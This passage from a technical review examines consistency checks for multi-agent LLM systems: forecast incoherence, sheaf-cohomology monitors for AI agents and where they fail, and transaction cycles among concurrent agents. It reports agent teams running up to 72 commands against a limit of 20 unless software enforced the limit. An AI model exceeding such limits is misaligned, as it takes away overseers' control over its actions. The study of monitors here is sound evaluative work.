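Ter Horst and colleagues call the holonomy trivial when the grid is the identity, so that every value returns only to itself. They claim that if the holonomy is trivial for the loop closed by each edge outside a spanning tree, probability tables that agree along the tree fit together as a whole. The claim is correct. The tables can be combined along the tree, as in Vorob'ev's theorem, and the remaining edges are then satisfied because no value can come back changed.

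However, their own proof is not sound. It relies on a more general theorem in the paper, that tables that agree on their overlaps always have exactly one joint distribution. The three analysts' tables are a counterexample because they agree on their overlaps but have no joint distribution. Even when a joint distribution exists, it may not be unique. For example, the A–B and B–C tables alone allow A and C to differ anywhere from 0% to 40% of the time.

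Consistency also doesn't require trivial holonomy. In the second urgency example, the grid isn't the identity, yet solutions exist. The grid can't show whether the analysts' probabilities fit together, because it records only what is possible. Its entries are all ones both at 60%, where a joint distribution exists, and at 80%, where none does.

The paper also proposes an algorithm that replaces each closing edge with a detour through an extra node and then treats the result as a tree. The result is not a tree, because each detour lengthens the loop without breaking it. With n nodes and c closing edges, the new graph has n + c nodes and n − 1 + 2c edges, which is c edges too many for a tree. The paper describes its experiments in general terms and gives no figures for them.

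### Forecasts that add up to 2.50

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies systems that split a forecasting question among several LLMs. In one example, the question is which kind of US AI start-up will have the largest stock market launch of 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Four specialists each get one of these answers as a separate yes-or-no question, and their probabilities add up to 2.50. The total should be 1, because exactly one answer will be right.

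Incoherent probabilities cost money if someone bets on them. If the system bought a ticket on each outcome that paid $1 if that outcome occurred, and paid the probability it had assigned as the price, it would spend $2.50 and get back $1 whichever outcome occurred.

Kotawala measures incoherence as the straight-line distance from the quoted probabilities q to the nearest coherent ones r:

ε = min √(Σ (q(i) − r(i))²)

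For a *partition*, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, the nearest coherent quotes usually come from subtracting an equal share of the excess from each. Here the excess is 1.50 and each share is 0.375, so the distance is √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75. (If a quote would become negative, it stops at zero and the others absorb the rest.)

Replacing q with r also repairs the contradiction. If the true probabilities obey the same rules, the repair reduces the squared error by at least ε². Suppose one specialist gives the Republican candidate 60% and another gives the Democrat 60%, in a race that one of them must win. The repair gives each candidate 50%. If the true chances are 70% and 30%, the squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.08, a drop of exactly ε² = 0.02. The repaired forecast is coherent but still off by 20 percentage points for each candidate.

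The main test used 469 groups of related questions. Kotawala randomly divided each group among four smaller models, doing this four times per group to produce 1,876 cases. Each model's own answers to a whole group were already coherent, so any incoherence came from mixing answers from different models.

| Relation between the questions | Cases with ε above zero |
|---|---|
| Partition | 94% |
| A and not-A | 66% |
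| A, B, and "A or B" | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | 33% |

ε easily exceeds zero, but often only slightly. In half of the 1,770 cases with usable forecasts and known outcomes, ε was no more than 0.004, and the repair made no measurable difference. Across all 1,770 cases, the repair lowered the mean squared error by 0.018, with most of the gain in the quarter of cases where ε exceeded 0.154. The financial benefit was clear for a bettor who staked money in proportion to the quotes, but close to zero for bettors whose rules already corrected incoherent quotes.

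Between 22% and 60% of the average incoherence remained when separate runs of a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, supplied the different answers. Averaging forecasts from every model on every question would remove the incoherence, because an average of coherent forecasts is coherent. With four models, though, this takes four times as many answers.

Kotawala also tried three fixes that rely on LLMs instead of geometry:

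| Fix | Partitions | Average ε before | Average ε after | Share still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each specialist web search results | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each specialist about the whole partition | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have another LLM combine the quotes | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% |
| Move to the nearest coherent quotes | 100 | 0.214 | 0 | 0% |

Search results didn't help, which is unsurprising because a specialist doesn't learn from them that its outcome competes with three others. The other two fixes helped on average but made some forecasts worse. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours the geometric repair, which receives the rule as an explicit formula, while the LLMs have to infer it from text.

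In the same paper, a reasoning model that could consult the specialists repeatedly before submitting all the quotes produced no incoherent forecasts in 200 trials, which weakens the conclusion that LLMs can't fix incoherence themselves. It needed about 6.7 calls per outcome, compared with one for the geometric repair. Heng's single agent, which could see all the vocabulary links, was similarly successful.

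Stronger models reduced the incoherence but didn't eliminate it. When Kotawala repeated the partition test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but ε was above zero in 97.8% of cases, a slightly larger share than before. GPT-5.5 had its reasoning mode switched off, so the rerun doesn't measure its full ability. Even with more reasoning, a specialist still wouldn't know what the others had quoted.

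### Constraints that no edge contains

The four specialists answer different questions, so the agent graph has no edges between them and their contradiction does not come from a loop. The total of 2.50 is also consistent with Vorob'ev's theorem. Four separate claims with those probabilities have a joint distribution, but it allows several of them to be true at once. The contradiction comes from adding the rule that exactly one claim is true, which involves all four claims and is not in any specialist's table.

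Some violations of such a rule show up in smaller groups. If four quotes total 2.50, at least one pair must total more than 1, which is impossible for outcomes that exclude each other. But four quotes of 0.3 total 1.2, even though any two or three of them total less than 1. When the total is too low, no smaller group can reveal it, because the missing probability could belong to an outcome outside the group.

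The same structure appears when agents overspend a shared budget through individually valid purchases. The constraint covers everyone's spending, so Heng's remedy is to add a node that contains all of it, such as a ledger. The agent graph then becomes a star around the ledger, and edge checks are enough again. Another option is to split the budget into fixed quotas, which replaces the shared constraint with a separate one for each agent.

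Heng tested both remedies in Study IV, using a task from TeamBench, a set of tests for teams of LLM agents with separate roles. The team had a planner, an executor and a verifier, all using gpt-6-sol, and could run at most 20 commands in total.

| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Team that can see the current count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses every command after the 20th | 0 of 5 |
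| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

The ordinary teams issued between 57 and 72 commands. Showing them the count cut the median from 70 to 29, which was still over the limit. With enforcement, every run stopped at exactly 20 commands, and the average score was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for the ordinary teams. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but they didn't have to meet a sign-off requirement that applied to the enforced teams. Five runs per arrangement, on one task and with one model, can't show how often teams exceed their limits in general.

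An earlier round of the study failed because the software guarded an internal tally that the task already limited and that didn't include the 22 to 67 shell commands the teams issued. The guard made no difference to the results in those 27 runs.

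## Sheaf-based monitors of what agents believe

Agents working on the same problem often describe it in different terms and keep records that only partly overlap, so no translation can turn one agent's whole record into another's. A *cellular sheaf* describes such a network by specifying what each connected pair of agents compares and in what form. Several developers have used sheaves to design monitors for AI agents, and some claim their monitors find contradictions that edge checks miss.

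### What a cellular sheaf consists of

A cellular sheaf on an agent graph has three parts:

- Each agent has a *state space*, the set of all lists of numbers that could describe its state.
- Each edge has a *comparison space* for the numbers that its two agents compare.
- Each agent has a *restriction map* for each of its edges. This is a matrix that turns the agent's state into the numbers for comparison.

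*6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mobile phone network. Three LLM agents watch the same cell (the area that one antenna serves) and score the stress on it from 0 to 100. They read different counters, so they don't all score the same things.

| Agent | User load | Signalling load | Mobility stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaling Watch | – | 85 | 55 |
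| Slice Guardian | 52 | – | 58 |
| Third agent | 44 | 80 | 57 |

The third agent has an edge to each of the others. For its edge with Signaling Watch, its restriction map is the matrix with rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). This matrix drops the user load and turns (44, 80, 57) into (80, 57).

The *difference operator* δ subtracts one agent's restricted state from the other's on every edge. Here it gives 85 − 80 = 5 and 55 − 57 = −2 on the edge with Signaling Watch, and 52 − 44 = 8 and 58 − 57 = 1 on the edge with Slice Guardian. A global assignment, also called a *global section*, is a set of states x with δx = 0. H0 is the space of all global sections.

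### A triangle with one flipped sign

Suppose A, B and C each hold one number and compare their numbers directly, so every restriction map is 1. In a second, "twisted" triangle, C's map on the edge C–A is −1, so A must equal −C. Each row of δ shows what happens on one edge, with the columns in the order A, B, C:

| Edge | Plain triangle | Twisted triangle |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
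| B–C | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |
| C–A | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, 1) |

In the plain triangle, δx = 0 whenever A = B = C. The three agents can agree on any number, so H0 has dimension 1. In the twisted triangle, A = B = C and A = −C can both hold only if all three values are zero, so H0 has dimension 0.

The dimension of the *first cohomology*, H1, is the number of independent directions in the edge data that δ cannot produce from any states. In the plain triangle, the differences B − A, C − B and A − C always add up to zero, so they have only two free dimensions, and H1 has dimension 3 − 2 = 1. In the twisted triangle, δ can produce any three numbers, so H1 has dimension 0.

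The *sheaf Laplacian* is the matrix L = δᵀδ. For these triangles it is

| Row | Plain triangle | Twisted triangle |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1, −1) | (2, −1, 1) |
| B | (−1, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, −1) |
| C | (−1, −1, 2) | (1, −1, 2) |

The number xᵀLx is the sum of the squared differences on all edges. If all three agents hold 1, it is 0 in the plain triangle and (1 + 1)² = 4 in the twisted one. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 3 and 3 for the plain triangle and 1, 1 and 4 for the twisted one. The smallest eigenvalue is the least total disagreement when the squares of the agents' numbers add up to 1, so if it is above zero, the agents can agree only if they all hold 0.

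When agents keep adjusting their states x to reduce their differences, x changes at the rate −Lx. In the plain triangle, the states settle on their average. In the twisted triangle, they all shrink to zero, like those of the mutual critics in Javed's model.

### Why H1 above zero is not a contradiction

H1 is non-zero in the plain triangle, where the agents can agree on any value, and zero in the twisted triangle, where they can agree only on zero. If 1 means yes, −1 means no and zero means neither, the twisted triangle is the three-agent example with A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. This is the opposite of what *A Categorial and Sheaf-Theoretic Semantics for Autonomic Component Ensembles* (2026) claims when it calls a non-zero H1 "a formal proof that certain global states of knowledge are impossible". Several designers of monitors for AI agents interpret H1 the same way as the paper.

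We can see why by counting dimensions:

dim H1 = dim H0 + total dimension of the comparison spaces − total dimension of the state spaces

The last two terms don't depend on the restriction maps, so changing a map can only raise or lower H0 and H1 together. Flipping the sign in the triangle lowered both from 1 to 0, and correcting it would raise both again. A monitor that raises an alert whenever H1 grows would therefore miss the flipped sign and raise an alert when it was corrected.

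When every agent in a connected network holds one number and compares it directly with its neighbors' numbers, the dimension of H1 equals the cycle rank, which is the number of independent loop tests someone could run, whether or not any would fail. Robinson (2024) notes that sheaf cohomology studies models "in the absence of data".

A contradiction also requires edge data. The clock offsets 20, 15 and −32 around a triangle add up to 3, so no clock values produce them, and their *class* in H1 is non-zero. If the last offset were −35, the class would be zero, although H1 would still have dimension 1. If no triangle counts as filled, the class corresponds to the harmonic part of the Hodge decomposition. But in the twisted triangle, some set of values produces any given edge data. For 20, 15 and −32, the values are A = −33.5, B = −13.5 and C = 1.5.

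The other useful signal is a loss of global sections. *PAGR* (2026), a design for checking what an LLM retrieves from a graph of facts, uses H0 as its main diagnostic instead of H1. When the maps are invertible, a global section corresponds to a starting state that comes back unchanged from every loop. So if each agent holds d numbers, H0 has dimension d exactly when every loop closes, which is the condition in the loop theorem. A monitor that only checks whether this dimension is above zero can miss a contradiction, because a loop that flips the sign of one of two numbers lowers it only from 2 to 1.

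H1 can be non-zero even without a loop. In an example from *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility* (2026), two agents share one edge, which has room for two numbers, but each agent can fill only the first. Nothing the agents hold can produce a difference in the second number, so H1 has dimension 1. The second number could stand for something they have to negotiate jointly. The paper concludes that researchers must fix the graph and the sheaf before testing, since a different choice can create or remove a class in H1.

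### An index that the planted faults cannot change

*Spectral Sheaf Heuristics for Consistency Detection in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bayat, 2026) proposes an index of consistency based on the eigenvalues of L. One of its inputs is an estimate of H1, calculated by counting the eigenvalues near zero and subtracting one. Bayat justifies this estimate with a theorem that the states with Lx = 0 include both H0 and H1.

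The theorem is wrong. If Lx = 0, then xᵀLx = 0, so every difference on every edge is zero and x is a global section. The solutions of Lx = 0 therefore make up only H0. *Logit-Boundary Geometric Belief Interfaces and Sparse Sheaf-Enclave Protocols* (2026), a paper on health records, gives the correct rule: H1 comes from a separate Laplacian that acts on edge data. For the plain triangle, Bayat's formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 instead of 1. For the twisted triangle, it gives 0 − 1 = −1, which is impossible for a dimension.

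One of Bayat's worked examples is a maze of 25 cells. An agent has a belief about which way it faces in each cell, and the restriction maps are rotations for the turns between neighbouring cells. The sample code chooses each turn at random from left, right and none, so even before anyone plants a fault, the turns around about three quarters of the maze's small squares don't bring the agent back to the direction it started in.

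The planted fault then reverses the agent's belief in the central cell. L depends only on the graph and the restriction maps, so changing a belief changes neither the eigenvalues nor the index. If the beliefs had been consistent beforehand, an edge check would find the fault on all four edges of that cell.

In another example, three robots place a target at (2, 3), (7, 8) and (5, 5) and compare these estimates directly. Many global sections exist, one for each position on which all three robots could agree, although Bayat concludes that there are none. The robots just disagree, and any two of them would notice this by comparing their estimates.

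*SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, also describes classes in H1 as genuine contradictions, but calculates its contradiction score from δ, which is an edge check. Its restriction maps relate the numerical representation of a memory in one project to the form expected in another. In its example, one project's memory contains "the API uses REST" and another's "the API uses GraphQL" (two ways for programs to exchange requests). Comparing two records doesn't require a loop check, and these two may not conflict at all, since different projects can use different interfaces.

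### SIGMA and Sheaf-Guarded Updates

The forum post *using sheaf cohomology for structural contradiction* describes SIGMA, which looks for contradictions in a knowledge graph and adds nodes to resolve them. The post's example is a ring of four nodes, A, B, C and D, with two numbers each. Three edges require both numbers to match. The edge between D and A flips the sign of the second number, so all four constraints can hold only if that number is zero at every node.

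This ring's H1, which the post presents as the contradiction, has dimension 1 and comes entirely from the number that has no fault. The two numbers never mix, so we can treat them as separate rings. The first number forms a plain ring, where H0 and H1 both have dimension 1, and the second forms a twisted ring, where both are zero.

SIGMA locates a fault by the squared difference on each edge. If every node holds (0, 1), only the flipped edge has a difference, and its square is 4. But if A and B hold (0, 1) while C and D hold (0, −1), the flipped edge has no difference, and the only difference is on the correct edge between B and C. The location SIGMA reports therefore depends on the states, much as the failed tests in the beam example depended on the choice of tree.

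To repair the ring, SIGMA inserts a node between D and A, and the post reports that H1 then falls to zero. If the new node holds two numbers like the others and each edge still compares two numbers, H0 must also be zero, so the nodes could agree only if all their values were zero. If the new node stores A's version and D's version side by side, the nodes can agree again, but only because nothing compares A with D any more.

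In SIGMA's main test, the graph grew from 150 to 515 nodes in 500 steps and settled at three edges per node. If every edge compares all the numbers its nodes hold, a graph of that size and density has an H1 of dimension at least 1,030 for each number per node. This holds whatever the nodes contain, so a non-zero H1 can't single out contradictions there. The post reports that a measure derived from the run gave 1 to 70 steps of warning before every major rise in contradictions. It also notes that this was a single run with structured inputs and that the reported H1 values were only proxies. *Lyapunov Stability of the Edge-Vertex Ratio in a Graph Dynamical System* (2026), whose run matches this one in size and length, derives its proxy from the Laplacian's eigenvalues near zero. For the usual Laplacian, these measure how close the graph is to having more global sections.

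*Sheaf-Guarded Updates*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, is almost certainly about the same system. Its abstract doesn't mention SIGMA, but it reports stability results for the same two quantities as the forum post. It also gives a median of 35 microseconds per edit on a graph of five million nodes. *Incremental Sheaf Cohomology on Cellular Complexes* (Volk, 2026) gives the same figures, as does the advertising for the software package *Sigma Guard* (invariantjason, 2026), whose code is in an account under Volk's name. SIGMA's promotional page, *The Economics of Truth* (2026), mentions a submission to an ICML workshop. These sources therefore amount to one line of evidence, without independent replication.

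The 35 microseconds covers recording an edit but not checking whether the graph is still consistent. Volk defers that check to a later "flush", which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The test graphs were synthetic, and comparisons with a full recomputation covered graphs of up to one million nodes.

If the maps are invertible, a simpler program can check for contradictions as soon as someone adds an edge. It keeps a spanning forest with a frame for every node. A new edge either joins two separate pieces, which can't cause a contradiction, or closes a loop, which takes one test to check. When two pieces join, the program recalculates the frames of the smaller piece. A node's piece at least doubles in size each time its frame is recalculated, so with five million nodes, no frame changes more than 22 times. Deleting edges is harder, and the program doesn't work for maps that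 lose information.

### What the tests planted and what they found

*Sheaf-Guarded Updates* reports three tests of accuracy. The first, ProofDAG, uses the dependencies between steps of mathematical proofs. When the software represented the steps exactly, it separated coherent from incoherent cases perfectly, and with 14% noise the F1 score was at least 0.94. These results came from testing δ one edge at a time, so ProofDAG gives no evidence that H1 improves detection.

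The second test used a graph from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The graph had 507 declarations and 954 dependencies that Lean had certified. The correct graph had no differences apart from rounding error, and the software detected all 62 corruptions the researchers planted.

The third test used statements in ordinary language. LLMs proposed changes to 990 lemmas (intermediate results in proofs) from ten areas of mathematics, and the differences for valid and contradictory proposals overlapped. According to the abstract, the overlap comes from the *loader*, the program that turns text into states and restriction maps, and the loader's accuracy is the main obstacle to letting the monitor decide which changes to accept.

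invariantjason's large demonstration involves a real loop fault. On a graph with five million nodes and about 40 million edges, each node held eight numbers, and one altered map shifted the eight numbers by one place. A list comes back unchanged from such a loop only if all eight numbers are equal, so H0 in the affected part of the graph fell from 8 to 1. The dimension count implies that H1 fell by seven as well. The exact check took 11.5 seconds. A program that had stored a frame for each node could have compared the altered map with the two frames at its ends, which takes a few multiplications of 8 × 8 matrices.

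| Test | Source of the restriction maps | Fault | Simpler check that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat, maze | Observed turns, random in the sample code | Reversed belief, planted | Edge check |
| Bayat, robots | Set by hand | Three different positions, planted | Edge check |
| SIGMA post, ring | Set by hand | One flipped sign, planted | Spanning-forest check |
| invariantjason, large graph | A stock of 1,024 matrices | One altered map, planted | Spanning-forest check |
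| *Sheaf-Guarded Updates*, Lean | Certified proof dependencies | 62 corruptions, planted | Probably an edge check |
| *Sheaf-Guarded Updates*, lemmas | A program that reads ordinary language | Contradictory proposals from LLMs | None shown; the sheaf check also failed to separate them |

The examples on SIGMA's promotional page don't need a loop either. In one, two contracts with the same partner set different payment deadlines, 30 days and 60 days. In Lin and colleagues' test, o4-mini reported almost every contradictory loop it was shown in a single prompt, which conflicts with the page's claim that every transformer (the type of neural network behind LLMs) is "provably blind to these contradictions".

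### Ratings from a language model

In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) proposed using an LLM to rate how well two claims fit together, from 0 to 10, and a sheaf to combine these local judgments into a global one. They tested the ratings but didn't build the global part.

One of their tests was a loop of three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two can be true together, but all three would require the earth's sky to be both blue and red. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate each pair 100 times. The models sometimes rated the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the earth is flat" lower. One GPT-4 answer rated this pair 5 and included the possibility that the earth would then have a red sky.

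Huntsman and colleagues take this as a sign that ratings can expose the contradiction. But the two claims are consistent with each other, so the lower rating is strictly an error. It happened to be useful because the model brought in the missing third claim from general knowledge. General knowledge would rarely supply the missing claim when agents hold private records. A more accurate model would rate all three pairs 10, and no calculation on those ratings could reveal that the claims conflict.

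A rating also can't serve as a restriction map, because it measures how well two claims fit, not what one implies for the other. For the global step, the researchers suggest translating claims into logical formulas, which a sheaf can also represent. The formulas would supply the missing implications, but someone would have to extract them correctly from the text. This could go wrong in the way GPT-3.5's ratings did when it sometimes rated "the earth is flat" as inconsistent with the claim that evolution has been proved, apparently because one is false and the other true.

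### Tying a loop to a measurement

The telecom design gets its restriction maps from a more dependable source, a public list of the counters each agent reads. Anyone can use this list to work out which scores two agents should compare. But maps that only drop scores, as in the example with three agents, can't produce a contradiction around a loop, because any score that isn't dropped along the way comes back unchanged. A loop contradiction requires agents that also use different scales, such as one whose 60 corresponds to another's 50.

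The earlier paper *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui et al., 2026) warns of "hidden disagreement", in which beliefs match on every link but no global assignment exists. This can't happen once the agents have committed to their beliefs, because committed beliefs that match on every link are themselves a global assignment. The paper also equates H1 with the cycle rank when each agent holds one number, but this is true only if every loop closes, as the twisted triangle shows.

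Its advice to tie at least one agent in each loop directly to hardware counters is better founded. In the twisted triangle, this would rule out the empty agreement on zero. If a counter fixes A at 1, the least total disagreement is 4/3, with B at 1/3 and C at −1/3. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Multi-Target Tracking using Cellular Sheaves* (2025) uses a related calculation to show when fixing some agents leaves the others no freedom. In a connected network where everyone compares the same numbers directly, one fixed agent is enough.

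We need to measure at least two agents to reveal an error that cancels around every loop, such as the 7 microseconds the clock added to each time stamp. We can treat the counters as one extra node with an edge to each measured agent. With k such edges, the cycle rank of a connected network rises by k − 1, so the first measurement adds no new loop test and each later measurement adds one.

The three-agent example also shows why agreement alone is weak evidence. Signaling Watch claims a user load of 70, although it reads no counters for user load. Slice Guardian reads this claim and reports 52, when its own counters point to about 35. Chergui and colleagues' audit rejects the 70 but accepts the 52, because Slice Guardian does have counters for user load. Comparing Slice Guardian's score with its own counters would expose the error it picked up from Signaling Watch, but comparing it with another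 agent's score might not.

In the earlier paper's case study, five small language models had to recognise a flood of connection requests. Four had no training on such events and mistook the overloaded cell for an idle one, but the fifth, Mobility Manager, was right. One of the four mistaken models then had to choose an action after receiving reports from the other four models, three of which had made the same mistake. It weighted each report by the sender's stated confidence and by how well the report matched what the sender's counters implied. Mobility Manager's report received a weight of 0.451 and the other three received between 0.036 and 0.172, and the receiver chose the right action in every trial. A rule that gave the least weight to the report that differed most would have ranked Mobility Manager last.

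The researchers had arranged the gap in training, but the models produced the mistaken reports themselves. The correct decisions came from the trust weights, without a loop test. Using edge differences to find faults can also mislead, since the largest differences here surrounded the only agent that was right.

### The case for and against sheaves

Sheaves are most useful when the spanning-forest check can't run. Suppose agent A records a price and a tax, B records a total, and C records a price. A and B check that A's price plus tax equals B's total, B and C check that the total is 1.2 times C's price, and A and C check that their prices match. A total of 120 doesn't determine both a price and a tax, so A's map to B has no inverse and the loop theorem doesn't apply.

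Solving δx = 0 still works, and it gives tax = 0.2 × price, a rule for A's own record that does not appear on any edge. If A's instructions set the tax at 10%, the only global section left is all zeros, so the monitor detects a contradiction before any agent enters a number. The same calculation handles agents with different vocabularies and overlaps of any size, as long as the relations are linear. When agents have entered numbers, δ also shows which pair disagrees, on which quantity and by how much.

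This works less well for a fault in a loop of maps. When a counter fixes A at 1 in the twisted triangle, the least-disagreement solution has a difference of size 2/3 on all three edges, so the flipped edge doesn't stand out. *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* (2026) defines a score for locating faults but doesn't test it, partly because disagreement in its own loop examples is similarly spread out. It also warns that the eigenvalues depend on how the numbers are measured. For example, if one edge compares lengths in millimetres instead of metres, its squared differences become a million times larger and can outweigh those on every other edge.

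More basically, someone has to supply the maps. They follow from the task for rotations, units and lists of counters, but a program has to infer them from text when the claims are in ordinary language. An error in a map can cause a false alarm or hide a real contradiction. In the most direct test of this step, on the 990 lemmas, the monitor could not reliably tell valid proposals from contradictory ones.

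Many relations between claims also aren't linear. In one of Bayat's examples, an agent learns from rewards, and the value of an action depends on the best action available next. The maximum in this rule isn't linear, so Bayat replaces it with a weighted sum, which changes the rule the monitor enforces. Riess (2026), in *Milestone 2*, points out that standard methods for reaching consensus fail for logical or task-based data, and proposes sheaves built from other kinds of mathematical objects. A linear sheaf can represent REST as 1 and GraphQL as −1, but its Laplacian would then move two disagreeing agents towards 0, which doesn't represent an interface that either could use.

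## Concurrent agents whose actions fit no order

Agents that share files or records usually change them as well as compare them. When several agents work at the same time, their changes can each be sensible but together produce a result that the agents could never have reached by taking turns. Database engineers have long dealt with this problem because many people use the same database at once.

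A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that belong together, such as checking an account balance and then withdrawing money. It either *commits*, which makes its writes permanent, or *aborts*, which discards them. A set of transactions is *serializable* if running them one at a time, in some order, would give the same result as their actual execution. That order can differ from the order in which they finished.

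### Three updates from one snapshot

Suppose a specification, a program and its tests each state a timeout: 10 seconds in the specification, 20 in the program and 30 in the tests. Three agents each bring one document into line with another:

- A reads the specification and updates the program.
- B reads the program and updates the tests.
- C reads the tests and updates the specification.

If all three agents read before any of them writes, the values move around the loop and the documents disagree as much as before. The table compares this result with that of every possible order.

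| Order | Specification | Program | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| All from one snapshot | 30 | 10 | 20 |

None of the six orders produces the last row, where all three original values survive. When agents take turns, the first one overwrites a value that no agent has copied yet, so at most two of the original values can survive.

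Any two of the updates fit some order. If only A and B work from the snapshot, the program ends at 10 and the tests at 20, just as if B had gone first and A second. Likewise, B and C fit the order C then B, and A and C fit the order A then C. Checking the updates in pairs would therefore find nothing wrong. Checking for conflicting writes would also find nothing, because each agent writes to a different document.

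### The dependency graph

A *dependency graph* has a node for each transaction and an arrow from T to U if T has to come before U. There are three kinds of arrow:

- *Write dependency:* U overwrites a value that T wrote.
- *Read dependency:* U reads a value that T wrote.
- *Anti-dependency:* U overwrites a value that T read.

The example has three anti-dependencies. C overwrites the specification that A read, so A must come before C. B overwrites the tests that C read, so C must come before B. A overwrites the program that B read, so B must come before A. No order satisfies all three, because A would have to come before itself.

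**An order that respects every dependency exists exactly when the graph has no directed cycle.** A cycle would require a transaction to come before itself, so no order is possible. If there is no cycle, at least one transaction has no arrow pointing to it. We can put that one first, remove it from the graph and repeat until none are left.

Respecting the dependencies means that every read returns the same version as before and every record goes through the same sequence of versions. This is slightly stricter than requiring only the same reads and final values. If a later write overwrites the earlier ones, a history with a cycle can still have the same reads and final values as some one-at-a-time order.

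Holonomy ignores the direction of the links and depends on what the translations do to a value, whereas a dependency arrow has a direction but no translation. If one transaction must precede two others, and both must precede a fourth, the four arrows form a closed path when direction is ignored, but the transactions still fit an order. Two transactions that must each precede the other form a directed cycle, even if their agents share only one edge in the agent graph. Dependencies are more like deadlines. Each arrow means "at least one place later", so every directed cycle is a negative cycle.

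### Kinds of cycle

In 2000, Adya, Liskov and O'Neil classified cycles by the arrows they contain. Kingsbury and Alvaro (2020), in *Elle*, build on this classification.

| Class | Arrows in the cycle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Only write dependencies | Two transactions write the same two records, and each overwrites the other on one of them |
| G1c | Write and read dependencies | Two transactions each read something the other wrote |
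| G-single | Exactly one anti-dependency | Two transactions read a counter at 5, and both set it to 6 |
| G2 | At least one anti-dependency | The three updates from one snapshot |

The counter is an example of a *lost update*. Suppose T writes 6 first and U then overwrites it. This means T must come before U. But T also overwrote the 5 that U had read, so U must come before T. If they had taken turns, the counter would be at 7.

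The classes matter because many databases let users accept some cycles in return for speed. Under *snapshot isolation*, for example, each transaction reads from a fixed snapshot, and the database rejects a transaction if another has meanwhile changed a record it is trying to write. This prevents the lost update but allows the three timeout updates. It would also allow two agents to overspend a shared budget if each read the other's spending and then recorded its own in a separate record.

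### How Elle finds cycles from outside

Databases don't always provide the guarantees they advertise. Kingsbury and Alvaro's checker, Elle, tests them using only the operations that users sent and the answers they got. But the arrows depend on the order of the versions, which the database may not reveal. If one user sets a number to 5 and another sets it to 7, their records don't show which write came first.

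Elle avoids this problem by choosing suitable test data. Each record is a list, and each write adds a unique number to the end of one. If a later read returns [1, 2, 3], the list must have been empty, then [1], then [1, 2]. Each number also identifies the transaction that added it. A set would reveal less, because {1, 2} doesn't show which number was added first.

In one run of the three updates, A finds the specification's list empty and adds 1 to the program's list. B finds the program's list empty and adds 2 to the tests' list. C finds the tests' list empty and adds 3 to the specification's list. Later reads return [3] for the specification, [1] for the program and [2] for the tests. Since A didn't see the 3, A came before C. The same reasoning puts C before B and B before A, which completes the cycle.

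Elle draws an arrow between two transactions only if the observations require it, so any cycle it reports is real. The proof of this assumes that no transaction read data from an aborted transaction or an intermediate value from another one. Elle checks for those faults separately, and they are more serious than most cycles. It can miss a cycle if a request timed out or if no transaction read a list after its last write.

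Checking serializability from arbitrary observations is NP-complete. An earlier checker by Kingsbury, which used a constraint solver to search for a valid order, became impractical beyond a hundred or so transactions and didn't show why no order existed. Once the arrows are known, finding a cycle takes time proportional to the number of transactions plus arrows. According to the *Elle* documentation on cljdoc, the software's running time grows roughly linearly with the length of the history and hardly depends on how many transactions run at once.

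Kingsbury and Alvaro tested Elle on four real databases. Jepsen, Kingsbury's database-testing project, also used Elle to show that PostgreSQL 12.3 sometimes violated the serializability it was supposed to guarantee. Surfing Complexity's *Who's afraid of serializability?* (2020) explains one counterexample, which involves only two lists. Developers can work through such a small case by hand, which makes the fault much easier to trace.

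### Waiting in a circle

Locks can prevent the impossible result in the timeout example, but they can also cause a *deadlock*, in which each agent waits for another and none can continue. Suppose each agent locks the document it reads and keeps it locked until it has finished. A can't update the program until B releases it, B is waiting for C to release the tests, and C is waiting for A to release the specification.

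A deadlock is also a directed cycle, but its arrows mean "is waiting for". The deadlock ends as soon as one agent releases its lock, whereas a dependency cycle among committed transactions stays in the history, and someone has to repair the result.

The usual way to avoid deadlocks is for every agent to take locks in the same order, such as alphabetically. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TraceFix* that an LLM could apply this rule without a hint. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote coordination rules for 48 tasks, and a model checker tested them by exploring every possible interleaving of the agents' steps within set limits. The rules for all nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt.

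Messages caused more trouble, with 18 of the 48 tasks needing repairs and 20 of the 29 repair attempts addressing deadlocks. In six of these, a coordinating agent stopped after a fixed number of messages while another agent was still retrying a failed step, so the coordinator would never read the extra message that the retry produced. Agents waiting for one that has already stopped are stuck without forming a cycle, so a monitor that looks only for cycles would miss them. Claude received the sequence of steps that led to each failure, and every task passed after at most four repairs.

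In a comparison on 15 tasks, repairing the rules reduced the share of runs ending in deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. (In a *livelock*, agents keep acting but make no progress.) Some failures remained because the software blocked undeclared locks and messages but didn't force agents to follow the verified order of steps.

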